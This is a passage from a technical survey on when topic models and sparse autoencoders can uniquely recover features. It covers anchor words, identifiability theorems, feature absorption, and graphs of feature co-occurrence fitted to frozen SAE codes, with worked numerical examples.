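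Under this assumption, they proved that an algorithm can learn both the topics and a matrix R, whose entry for two topics is the average product of their shares in a document. The result covers the correlated topic model and pachinko allocation as well as LDA.

Suppose 60% of documents are entirely about astronomy and the rest are about biology. Half of the biology documents are one quarter genetics and three quarters disease, and the other half are the reverse. Genetics and disease each make up 20% of all text. Their entry in R is 0.075, compared with 0.04 if their shares were uncorrelated, so they are positively correlated. The vocabulary has four words:

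| Topic | allele | patient | cell | galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Disease | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Astronomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm has to reconstruct this table from how often words occur in the same document. If we pick two words at random from one document, the probabilities for the second word, given the first, are:

| First word | allele | patient | cell | galaxy |
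|---|---|---|---|---|
| allele | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 |
| patient | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| cell | 0.225 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0 |
| galaxy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, give a fast version of the method:

1. Find the anchor words. "Cell" can come from genetics or disease, so its row is a weighted average of the rows for "allele" and "patient". If we treat the rows as points, the anchor words are the corners and all other words lie between them. The algorithm starts with the point farthest from the origin, "galaxy". It then repeatedly adds the point farthest from the subspace spanned by those already found, which gives "patient" and then "allele".
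2. Write every other row as a weighted average of the anchor rows. The row for "cell" is 0.75 times the row for "allele" plus 0.25 times the row for "patient", so 75% of the occurrences of "cell" come from genetics.
3. Compute the topics. "Allele" makes up 8% of all words and "cell" 16%. Genetics accounts for all of the 8% and for three quarters of the 16%, which is 12%. Its word probabilities are therefore 0.4 and 0.6.
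4. Compute R. A random pair of words is "allele" followed by "patient" with probability 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024. This must equal 0.4 × 0.8 times the entry for genetics and disease, so the entry is 0.075.

None of these steps uses a Dirichlet distribution or assumes that topics are independent.

The method fails if the shares of two topics always keep the same ratio. If every biology document were half genetics and half disease, the rows for "allele" and "patient" would be identical, and nothing in the table would separate the two topics. R would then be singular, meaning it has no inverse. The theorem requires a number of documents that grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how far R is from singular. In the example, γ is 0.25. If the biology documents were split 45 to 55 instead of 25 to 75, γ would be 0.01, and the theorem would require 625 times as many documents. In all these cases, genetics and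 disease always occur in the same documents, so topics can be recovered without ever appearing apart, but their shares have to vary.

Arora, Ge and colleagues used synthetic documents to test how correlation affects topic recovery. They generated the documents from 100 topics learned from *New York Times* articles, divided the topics into ten groups, and added correlation within each group. The error in the recovered topics increased with the correlation and decreased with more documents. With unlimited data, the error was the same with or without correlation. The remaining error came from topics without a perfect anchor word, and it almost disappeared when they added an artificial anchor word to every topic.

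Recovering the topics and R does not always recover the whole prior. Arora, Ge and Moitra point out that two pachinko allocation models with different upper nodes can produce exactly the same distribution of topic proportions. Even someone who knew the topics perfectly could not tell which set of upper nodes is the true one.

### Topics without anchor words

Tensor methods don't need anchor words because they also count how often three words occur together. If topics are uncorrelated, the table of triples reduces to a sum with one term per topic, and this sum determines the topics. A Dirichlet prior adds extra terms, but their form is known, so one can subtract them. Correlated topics leave unknown terms that combine, for example, genetics with disease. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) explains that the topics are then generally not identifiable without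 a further assumption, such as sparse topics. Triples also require much more data, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs of words but 167 billion triples.

Huang and colleagues' own method uses only pairs. If the columns of C are the topics, the table of word pairs is

P = CRCᵀ

CRCᵀ has the same form as the covariance DΣDᵀ for Gaussian codes. It also has the same ambiguity, because one can replace C with CA for any invertible matrix A and adjust R to keep the product unchanged. The method considers only topics with non-negative probabilities that sum to one. Among these solutions, it chooses the one whose R has the determinant closest to zero.

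This choice rules out blended topics. Replacing C with CA divides R's determinant by the square of A's determinant. If the new topics are blends of the true ones, A's determinant is at most 1 in absolute value, so R's determinant cannot shrink. For example, replacing genetics with a blend of 90% genetics and 10% disease multiplies R's determinant by 1/0.9², or about 1.23.

The other danger is a topic made by subtraction, such as genetics minus a little disease. An anchor word for disease, such as "patient", prevents this because the subtraction would give it a negative probability. Huang and colleagues prove that a weaker condition, "sufficiently scattered", is enough. With three topics, it holds if each topic shares with each of the other two a word that is more than twice as probable in it as in the other topic. "Allele" could then appear in the disease topic too. R must still be nonsingular,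 so topics that always occur in a fixed ratio remain inseparable.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with four anchor-word methods on two collections of news articles. With ten topics, their method sorted the articles of one collection into their known categories with 85% accuracy, compared with 49–59% for the others. On the other collection, its accuracy was 59%, compared with 35–52%. In one example with five topics, an anchor-word method selected "predicts" and "slipping" as anchors and produced two topics about the same political scandal. However, every article in these collections belonged to a single category, so the comparison provides little evidence about topics that often appear in the same document.

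### Anchors for activations

An activation vector has coordinates instead of words. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, extended the idea of anchors to data of this kind. In their model, a neural network computes each coordinate from a few underlying variables, or factors. They assume that every factor has at least two anchor coordinates, which depend on that factor alone and in the same way. (They call these "anchor features", because in their paper a feature is a coordinate of the data.)

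The factors may be correlated, but each factor's variance must exceed the absolute value of its covariance with any other. Two anchors of the same factor then vary together more closely than anchors of different factors do, so the covariance matrix of the data can be used to identify which coordinates anchor the same factor. If every article about sports also discussed politics and vice versa, this difference would disappear.

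One concept may still imply another. If 20% of texts mention an animal and 5% mention a dog, the variances are 0.16 and 0.0475, and the covariance is 0.04. The anchor assumption also rules out absorption. In the earlier example, the first coordinate depends only on animal and the second only on dog. The composite dog feature uses both coordinates, so animal would have no anchor. Moran and colleagues' proof is for Gaussian factors, but *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) gives a new proof that allows more general distributions.

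Moran and Krishnan also apply the model to data from several studies, such as gene activity in patients with different diseases. In a linear model, the study-specific factors can absorb everything the studies share without changing the fit, much as a dog feature can absorb the content of the animal feature. Moran and Krishnan prove that their sparse model identifies which factors are shared and which are specific.

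Moran and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with two factors and seven coordinates, varying the correlation between the factors from 0 to 0.8. The method recovered the factors better than an ordinary variational autoencoder at every correlation level. Recovery stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.4 and declined beyond that. They fitted the model with a prior that treats the factors as independent. This false assumption did little harm at moderate correlations, apparently because the sparse links between factors and coordinates were enough to identify the right solution.

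These conditions are much less plausible for a language model's activations. If each concept needs two anchor coordinates, a layer of 512 neurons can have anchors for at most 256 concepts, but under the superposition hypothesis the layer represents more than 512. The neuron that responded to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean could not be an anchor for any of them. Huang and colleagues' method would not work directly either, because it needs topics to be non-negative, while feature directions can have negative coordinates.

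An alternative is to look for anchors among the inputs. If a text is about genetics and nothing else, its activation vector points in the genetics direction. When there are no more concepts than dimensions and all strengths are non-negative, every other input is a positive combination of such single-concept inputs, so they are the corners of the data, as anchor words were in the table above.

This version fails when one concept implies another. Texts about cats have the vector (1, 0) and texts about dogs have (1, 1), so these two vectors are the corners. A learner that used the corners as features would learn the absorbed dictionary. When there are more concepts than dimensions, a concept's direction may also lie between those of other concepts, as (1, 1) lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and then it is not a corner.

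### Enough combinations

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that features can be recovered without either kind of anchor. Suppose there are m features, at most k are active in any input, and no two different codes with at most k active features produce the same vector. Suppose also that, for every possible set of k features, the data contain k + 1 inputs that use this set with randomly drawn strengths. Then, with probability one, any other dictionary of m features that reproduces all the inputs with at most k active features per input is the same up to order and scale. The proof extends the earlier argument about planes to k-dimensional subspaces.

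The theorem requires every combination to occur, but not at any particular rate. Whether genetics and disease occur together in 1% of inputs or in 6% affects only how many inputs are needed to observe the rarest combination. Correlation is therefore compatible with uniqueness. But if every dog is an animal, "dog" never occurs without "animal", and no prior can supply the missing evidence.

The required number of inputs is also far too large to collect. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are about 10⁹⁶ possible combinations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer expected fewer inputs to be enough.

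### Conditions for sparse autoencoders

Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to any method that finds a perfect sparse reconstruction, but an SAE's encoder may not be able to find one. *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights. It proves that this SAE recovers the true features if they are extremely sparse, the activation function produces sparse codes, and the SAE has at least as many features as there are concepts.

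This result does not allow correlation, because it assumes that all concepts are independent and equally frequent. "Extremely sparse" also means that each concept's chance of being present approaches zero, so nearly every non-empty input contains just one concept, which is in effect the condition of single-concept inputs again. For 99.5% of non-empty inputs to contain a single concept, inputs can average only 0.01 concepts, whereas a typical SAE has dozens of active features per input.

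Cui and colleagues argue that the three conditions are also necessary, but their counterexample for sparsity does not work for ReLU. It has three concepts with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and only the first two are present, each with strength 1. The encoder computes (1, 1, −1), and ReLU turns this into (1, 1, 0), which is the correct code. Recovery fails as they intend only for TopK with k = 1. For less sparse data, they propose giving less weight in the loss to coordinates that mix many concepts, and report that this makes features more interpretable.

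*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* has a theorem that does allow correlation. It compares two SAEs trained on the same data and gives conditions under which their directions and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. Apart from some technical conditions, it assumes that:

- The features active in any two inputs, taken together, are not too far from perpendicular.
- For every feature, some two inputs share that feature and no other, and for every pair of features, some two inputs contain one each and share nothing.
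- When a set of features is active, their strengths vary in all possible directions and not in fixed proportions.
- Both SAEs reconstruct every input with a very small error.

The third assumption plays the same role as the condition that R be non-singular. When the researchers formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found that their original version of this assumption was too weak, and they have since corrected it.

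The theorem concerns whether SAEs learn the same features, not whether those features are the true ones. As noted earlier, the true animal and dog features violate the second assumption. But in an absorbed dictionary, the composite dog feature fires without the animal feature, so two texts about dogs can share the dog feature alone. Two SAEs could therefore meet all the assumptions and agree on the absorbed dictionary.

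The fourth assumption is very demanding. For 40 active features, the proof requires an error below about 0.7% of the input vector's length, even in the best case. The TopK SAE that the researchers trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on vectors of length one, which corresponds to an error of about 41% of the length. The theorem therefore explains what could make SAEs stable, but it does not guarantee that the ones they trained are stable.

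| Result | Allows correlation | Allows one concept to imply another | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor methods | No | No | Uncorrelated topics, or a Dirichlet prior |
| Anchor words | Yes | Yes | A word unique to each topic |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Enough distinctive words |
| Moran and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Two coordinates unique to each factor |
| Hillar and Sommer | Yes | No | Every combination of k features |
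| Cui and colleagues | No | No | Almost only single-concept inputs |
| *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* | Yes | No | Inputs that share a single feature |

The three results that allow one concept to imply another all depend on words or coordinates that some concepts don't affect. Language model activations probably have too few coordinates for this, so implication between concepts, which causes absorption, remains the hardest case for these models.

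### Measured stability

The same paper tests three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one after another. The first allows negative activations. The second adds a penalty that pushes features active on the same input towards being perpendicular. The researchers call the SAE with these two changes an identifiable SAE. The third change replaces the single-pass encoder with one that revises its code five times.

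The table gives the overlap between the active features of two runs, then the average similarity of their directions. Both synthetic data sets have 4,096 concepts in 768 dimensions. The concepts' directions are random in one data set and clustered in the other.

| SAE | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, clustered | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.63 | 0.40 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.84 |
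| With negative activations | 0.49 / 0.94 | 0.39 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.52 / 0.86 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.49 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.59 / 0.85 |
| With the new encoder as well | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.38 / 0.80 | 0.36 / 0.81 |

On synthetic data, the full method is almost perfectly stable. On real activations, the new encoder gives the best reconstruction but the least stable features. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. On Pythia-160M, the most stable version allows negative activations but omits the penalty that the theory suggested. The penalty did raise the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47 when a separate search computed the codes from the trained dictionary, so the encoder is part of the problem.

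The synthetic tests also leave out correlation between concepts. The researchers drew every concept's strength independently and kept only the largest ones, and the clusters in the second data set group similar directions, not concepts that occur together. The theorem permits correlated concepts, but these experiments do not show whether the method recovers them.

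## Learning features first and their dependence afterwards

A learner with a structured prior has to find the features and their dependence together, and many combinations of the two can fit the same data. The alternative is to train a flat SAE, freeze it, and estimate from its codes how the features depend on one another.

Freezing keeps the dictionary comparable across studies. Feature 6510 in the Gemma Scope SAE described earlier, which responds to most words starting with S, stays the same whatever graph someone builds on top of it. Researchers can reuse its description and build one graph for medical texts and another for legal texts from the same features. A wrong graph leaves the dictionary unchanged, so they can discard it. In joint training, a wrong link changes the features, and the changed features may then seem to confirm the link.

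Freezing the features also makes their dependence easier to identify. With fixed codes, a pairwise model generally has only one set of parameters that reproduces how often each feature is active and how often each pair is active together. The remaining ambiguity is in the dictionary, since another training run may produce different features and therefore a different graph.

Groups of features may be more reproducible than individual features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) compared SAEs of several designs trained on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The feature directions matched poorly between SAEs, as did the activations on random text. But on inputs that varied a single concept, such as the year or a colour, the codes of different SAEs had much the same structure. The researchers chose these inputs using labels, so it is unclear whether a graph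 fitted without labels would be similarly reproducible.

### Counting joint activations

The simplest graph links features that are often active together. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues built one from a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 16,000 features. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two features as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same 256-token block. They grouped the features by the correlation between their on/off states. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another that included long scientific papers.

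Blocks of this length mostly reveal which features share a subject. Suppose 10% of blocks contain code, and two features, one for closing brackets and one for import statements, are each active in half of these blocks, independently of each other, and almost never elsewhere. Each is then active in 5% of all blocks. If they were also independent over all blocks, they would occur together in 0.25% of them. They occur together in 2.5%, which gives a correlation of 0.47, not far below the 0.56 for genetics and disease in the earlier example.

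O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used co-occurrence to find "feature families", each with a general parent and several specific children. Their SAEs decomposed embeddings of paper abstracts in astronomy and machine learning. They built the graph as follows:

1. Keep only features whose descriptions predict their activity well.
2. For each pair, compute the share of one feature's abstracts in which the other is also active, and drop values below a threshold of 0.1.
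3. Keep the strongest links that together form a tree.
4. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one.

They then removed the parents and repeated the procedure to find smaller, overlapping families. The ratio of parent-child to sibling co-occurrence was about 11 in an astronomy SAE with 3,072 features but only 1.2 in a machine learning SAE with 9,216 features, so the parents in the second SAE were barely distinguishable from the other members of their families.

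The second and fourth steps favour frequent features. A feature active in 20% of abstracts passes the threshold with every other feature, even if it is independent of all of them. It then becomes the parent of any rarer feature it is linked to. The activation rule in *Tree SAE* had the same problem.

Checking which features are active together in text units of different sizes can help separate close relations from shared subjects. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) first selects the features relevant to a textbook's field, then records which are active in each sentence and groups the sentences into paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Features that are active together only at the chapter level probably share a subject, while those that are also active in the same sentences may be more closely related.

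### Direct links from an Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model to the codes of a frozen SAE. The model has a bias for each feature and a coupling for each pair, and a coupling of zero means that two features are independent given the states of all the others. Peleg and colleagues instead used the same distribution, called a Boltzmann machine, as a prior.

In the code example, suppose the dictionary also has a feature that is active on exactly the blocks that contain code. The coupling between brackets and imports is then zero, because the code feature explains why they occur together. Without that feature, the coupling is about 0.90, slightly above the 0.87 for genetics and disease. The model can therefore remove the effect of a shared subject only if the dictionary represents that subject well.

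Computing the exact likelihood requires summing over every possible set of active features. Bhalla and colleagues avoided this by maximising the probability of each feature's state given the states of the others. This amounts to a logistic regression of each feature on all the others, much like the lasso regressions Blei and Lafferty used to build their topic graph.

They wanted to find features that jointly represent one continuous concept. In Llama's activations, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle and the years on a helix. Such a curved, low-dimensional shape is called a manifold. An SAE can cover one in different ways, which leave different signs in the couplings:

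| Regime | How features cover the manifold | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A few features, all active at every point | Positive |
| Shattering | Many features, each active in its own region | Negative |
| Dilution | Many overlapping features, several active at each point | Mixed |

Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by the absolute size of their couplings, so features for Monday and Tuesday could be in the same group even if they were never active on the same token. They then checked whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation in each group's codes.

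On synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true groups, most clearly when the SAE had about 8 to 16 active features per input. On Llama, the SAEs were mostly in the dilution regime, but the method still recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group that nobody had specified, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

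The Ising model may not have been necessary. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of one feature being active given another separated the three groups most cleanly, and the conditional probability requires only counting. Similarity between feature directions and correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them. Nine features are too few to rank the two successful measures, and these features may not have had the indirect links that the Ising model is designed to remove.

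A more elaborate graph does not always organise features better. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) represented each feature by a graph of the tokens around its activations, clustered the features, and measured how far each cluster contained a single type of token, such as letters or symbols. Clusters based on the graphs scored 0.760, while clusters based on simple token counts scored 0.854.

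Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training "a workaround, not a solution", because many features respond to several parts of a manifold or to unrelated concepts. This makes the couplings between features less clear.

### Merging features into topics

Girrbach and Akata also organised the features of a frozen SAE, but by the similarity of their words instead of their joint activity. They learned a word distribution for each feature, with a separate background distribution to absorb words that are common everywhere. They then averaged the embeddings of each feature's most probable words and clustered the results with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Each cluster becomes a topic, and its word distribution is the average of its features' distributions, weighted by how much each feature is used in the data. Changing the number of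 topics requires rerunning only the clustering.

They compared the merged topics with eight neural topic models on five text collections and three image collections. A language model did the word-intrusion task and rated how well each topic's words belong together. Diversity is the average distance between the words of different topics. For each measure, the table gives the merged topics' score, then the best score among the other models.

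| Data and topics | Intruders found | Coherence rating out of 100 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 50 | 54.3% / 44.6% | 77.3 / 70.2 | 3.67 / 3.87 |
| Text, 500 | 40.5% / 31.8% | 71.2 / 59.6 | 3.57 / 3.70 |
| Images, 50 | 42.6% / 42.3% | 85.1 / 80.4 | 3.70 / 3.94 |
| Images, 500 | 36.5% / 31.1% | 84.4 / 74.1 | 3.53 / 3.83 |

The merged topics were the most coherent in every row, and their lead in ratings grew with the number of topics. Their diversity was second-best on text but middling on images. The clustering groups features with similar words, which directly favours coherence, and no person judged the topics.

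These results show that a flat dictionary can supply readable topics, but they don't show that modelling dependence helps. Features for Monday and Tuesday could easily share a topic without ever being active together, and features for genetics and disease could fall into different topics even though they are correlated. Clustering the same features by co-occurrence would have tested whether modelling dependence improves the topics.

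### When the dictionary is wrong

A graph fitted afterwards describes the codes, so errors in the codes carry over into the graph. Suppose again that 80% of texts mention no animal, 15% mention another animal such as a cat, and 5% mention a dog. The codes below list the animal feature first and the dog feature second.

| | Separate features | Composite dog feature |
|---|---|---|
| No animal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
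| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Chance that animal is active when dog is | 100% | 0% |
| Correlation of on/off states | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| Ising coupling | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |

With the composite feature, a co-occurrence graph has no link between animal and dog, and an Ising model represents them as mutually exclusive, like Monday and Tuesday. More text makes this wrong conclusion more certain, because every text about a dog gives the same code. A graph of on/off states also does not show the soft absorption that Grandien and colleagues describe, because the parent feature stays active.

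Composite features can even make the features for independent concepts dependent. *Broken Latents*, a study of toy SAEs, describes an SAE with eight features trained on four independent concepts, each present in 20% of inputs. One of the spare features represented the first two concepts together, and the features for the individual concepts did not fire when it did. If this happens on every input that contains both concepts, each individual feature is active on 16% of inputs and the two are never active together, which gives them a correlation of −0.19.

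A dictionary with too few features can cause the opposite error. Another SAE in *Broken Latents* had five features for 20 concepts. Two of the concepts it represented always occurred with a third that had no feature of its own. The features for those two concepts each included part of the third, so they fired weakly when it appeared alone. A graph would therefore link them because of inputs that contain neither of their main concepts. Raising the threshold for counting a feature as active would remove this link in the toy data, where the weak activations formed separate peaks. In real language models, the peaks seem to overlap, so a good threshold is harder to find.

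Errors of this kind may be most common where dependence is strongest. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) analyses one SAE training algorithm and finds that it recovers all the features only if their co-occurrence stays below a critical threshold. Other SAEs can do better. For example, a BatchTopK SAE with the correct L0 recovered concepts with correlations of 0.4 in the toy experiments. Still, a flat SAE may be worst at representing the pairs most worth linking. This could help explain why Shen and colleagues found more reliable links by training the features and the graph together.

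### Checking a link

The first check is to fit the graph on some documents, use it to predict which features are active in others, and compare its predictions with those of a model that uses only how often each feature is active. This exposes links that arose by chance, but links due to shared subjects or absorption will predict new documents just as well as genuine ones, because their causes are present in those documents too.

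To test whether two features occur together only because they share a subject, one can repeat the count within that subject. In code blocks alone, brackets and imports occur together 25% of the time, as chance predicts for two features that are each active half the time. By contrast, animal and dog features that work correctly stay correlated in any collection that mentions dogs and other animals.

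Detecting absorption requires a check that does not rely on the SAE's own codes. For a known concept, a linear probe can serve as this check, as in the first-letter test. Another is to set a feature to zero and observe what the model loses. A text about a dog has the activation vector (1, 1). With separate features, zeroing the dog feature leaves (1, 0), which still represents an animal. With the composite feature, it leaves (0, 0), so the animal content is lost too.

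| Pair | Active together | Within one subject | Effect of zeroing the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and dog, separate features | Whenever dog is active | Still linked | Animal content remains |
| Animal and dog, composite dog feature | Never | Never | Animal content disappears |
| Brackets and imports | Often | As often as chance predicts | Bracket content remains |
| Cat and dog, in texts about one animal | Never | Never | No cat content to lose |

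Interventions also need a control. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that steering with an SAE feature generally affected many concepts, even when concepts were uncorrelated in the training data and each feature seemed to correspond to at most one concept. Losing animal content after zeroing the "dog" feature is therefore evidence of absorption only if unrelated concepts, such as colour or tense, change much less.

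Few studies have tested their graphs this way. O'Neill and colleagues changed the activations of whole feature families in search queries and asked a language model which concept had changed. Families worked about as well as single features, but they gave better results than rewriting the query in words only when their activations were lowered. This tests whether a family as a whole has a recognisable meaning, but not whether the links inside it are right. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations along known manifolds, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. They had located these manifolds with labelled examples, so the groups that the Ising model found without labels still need to be tested separately.
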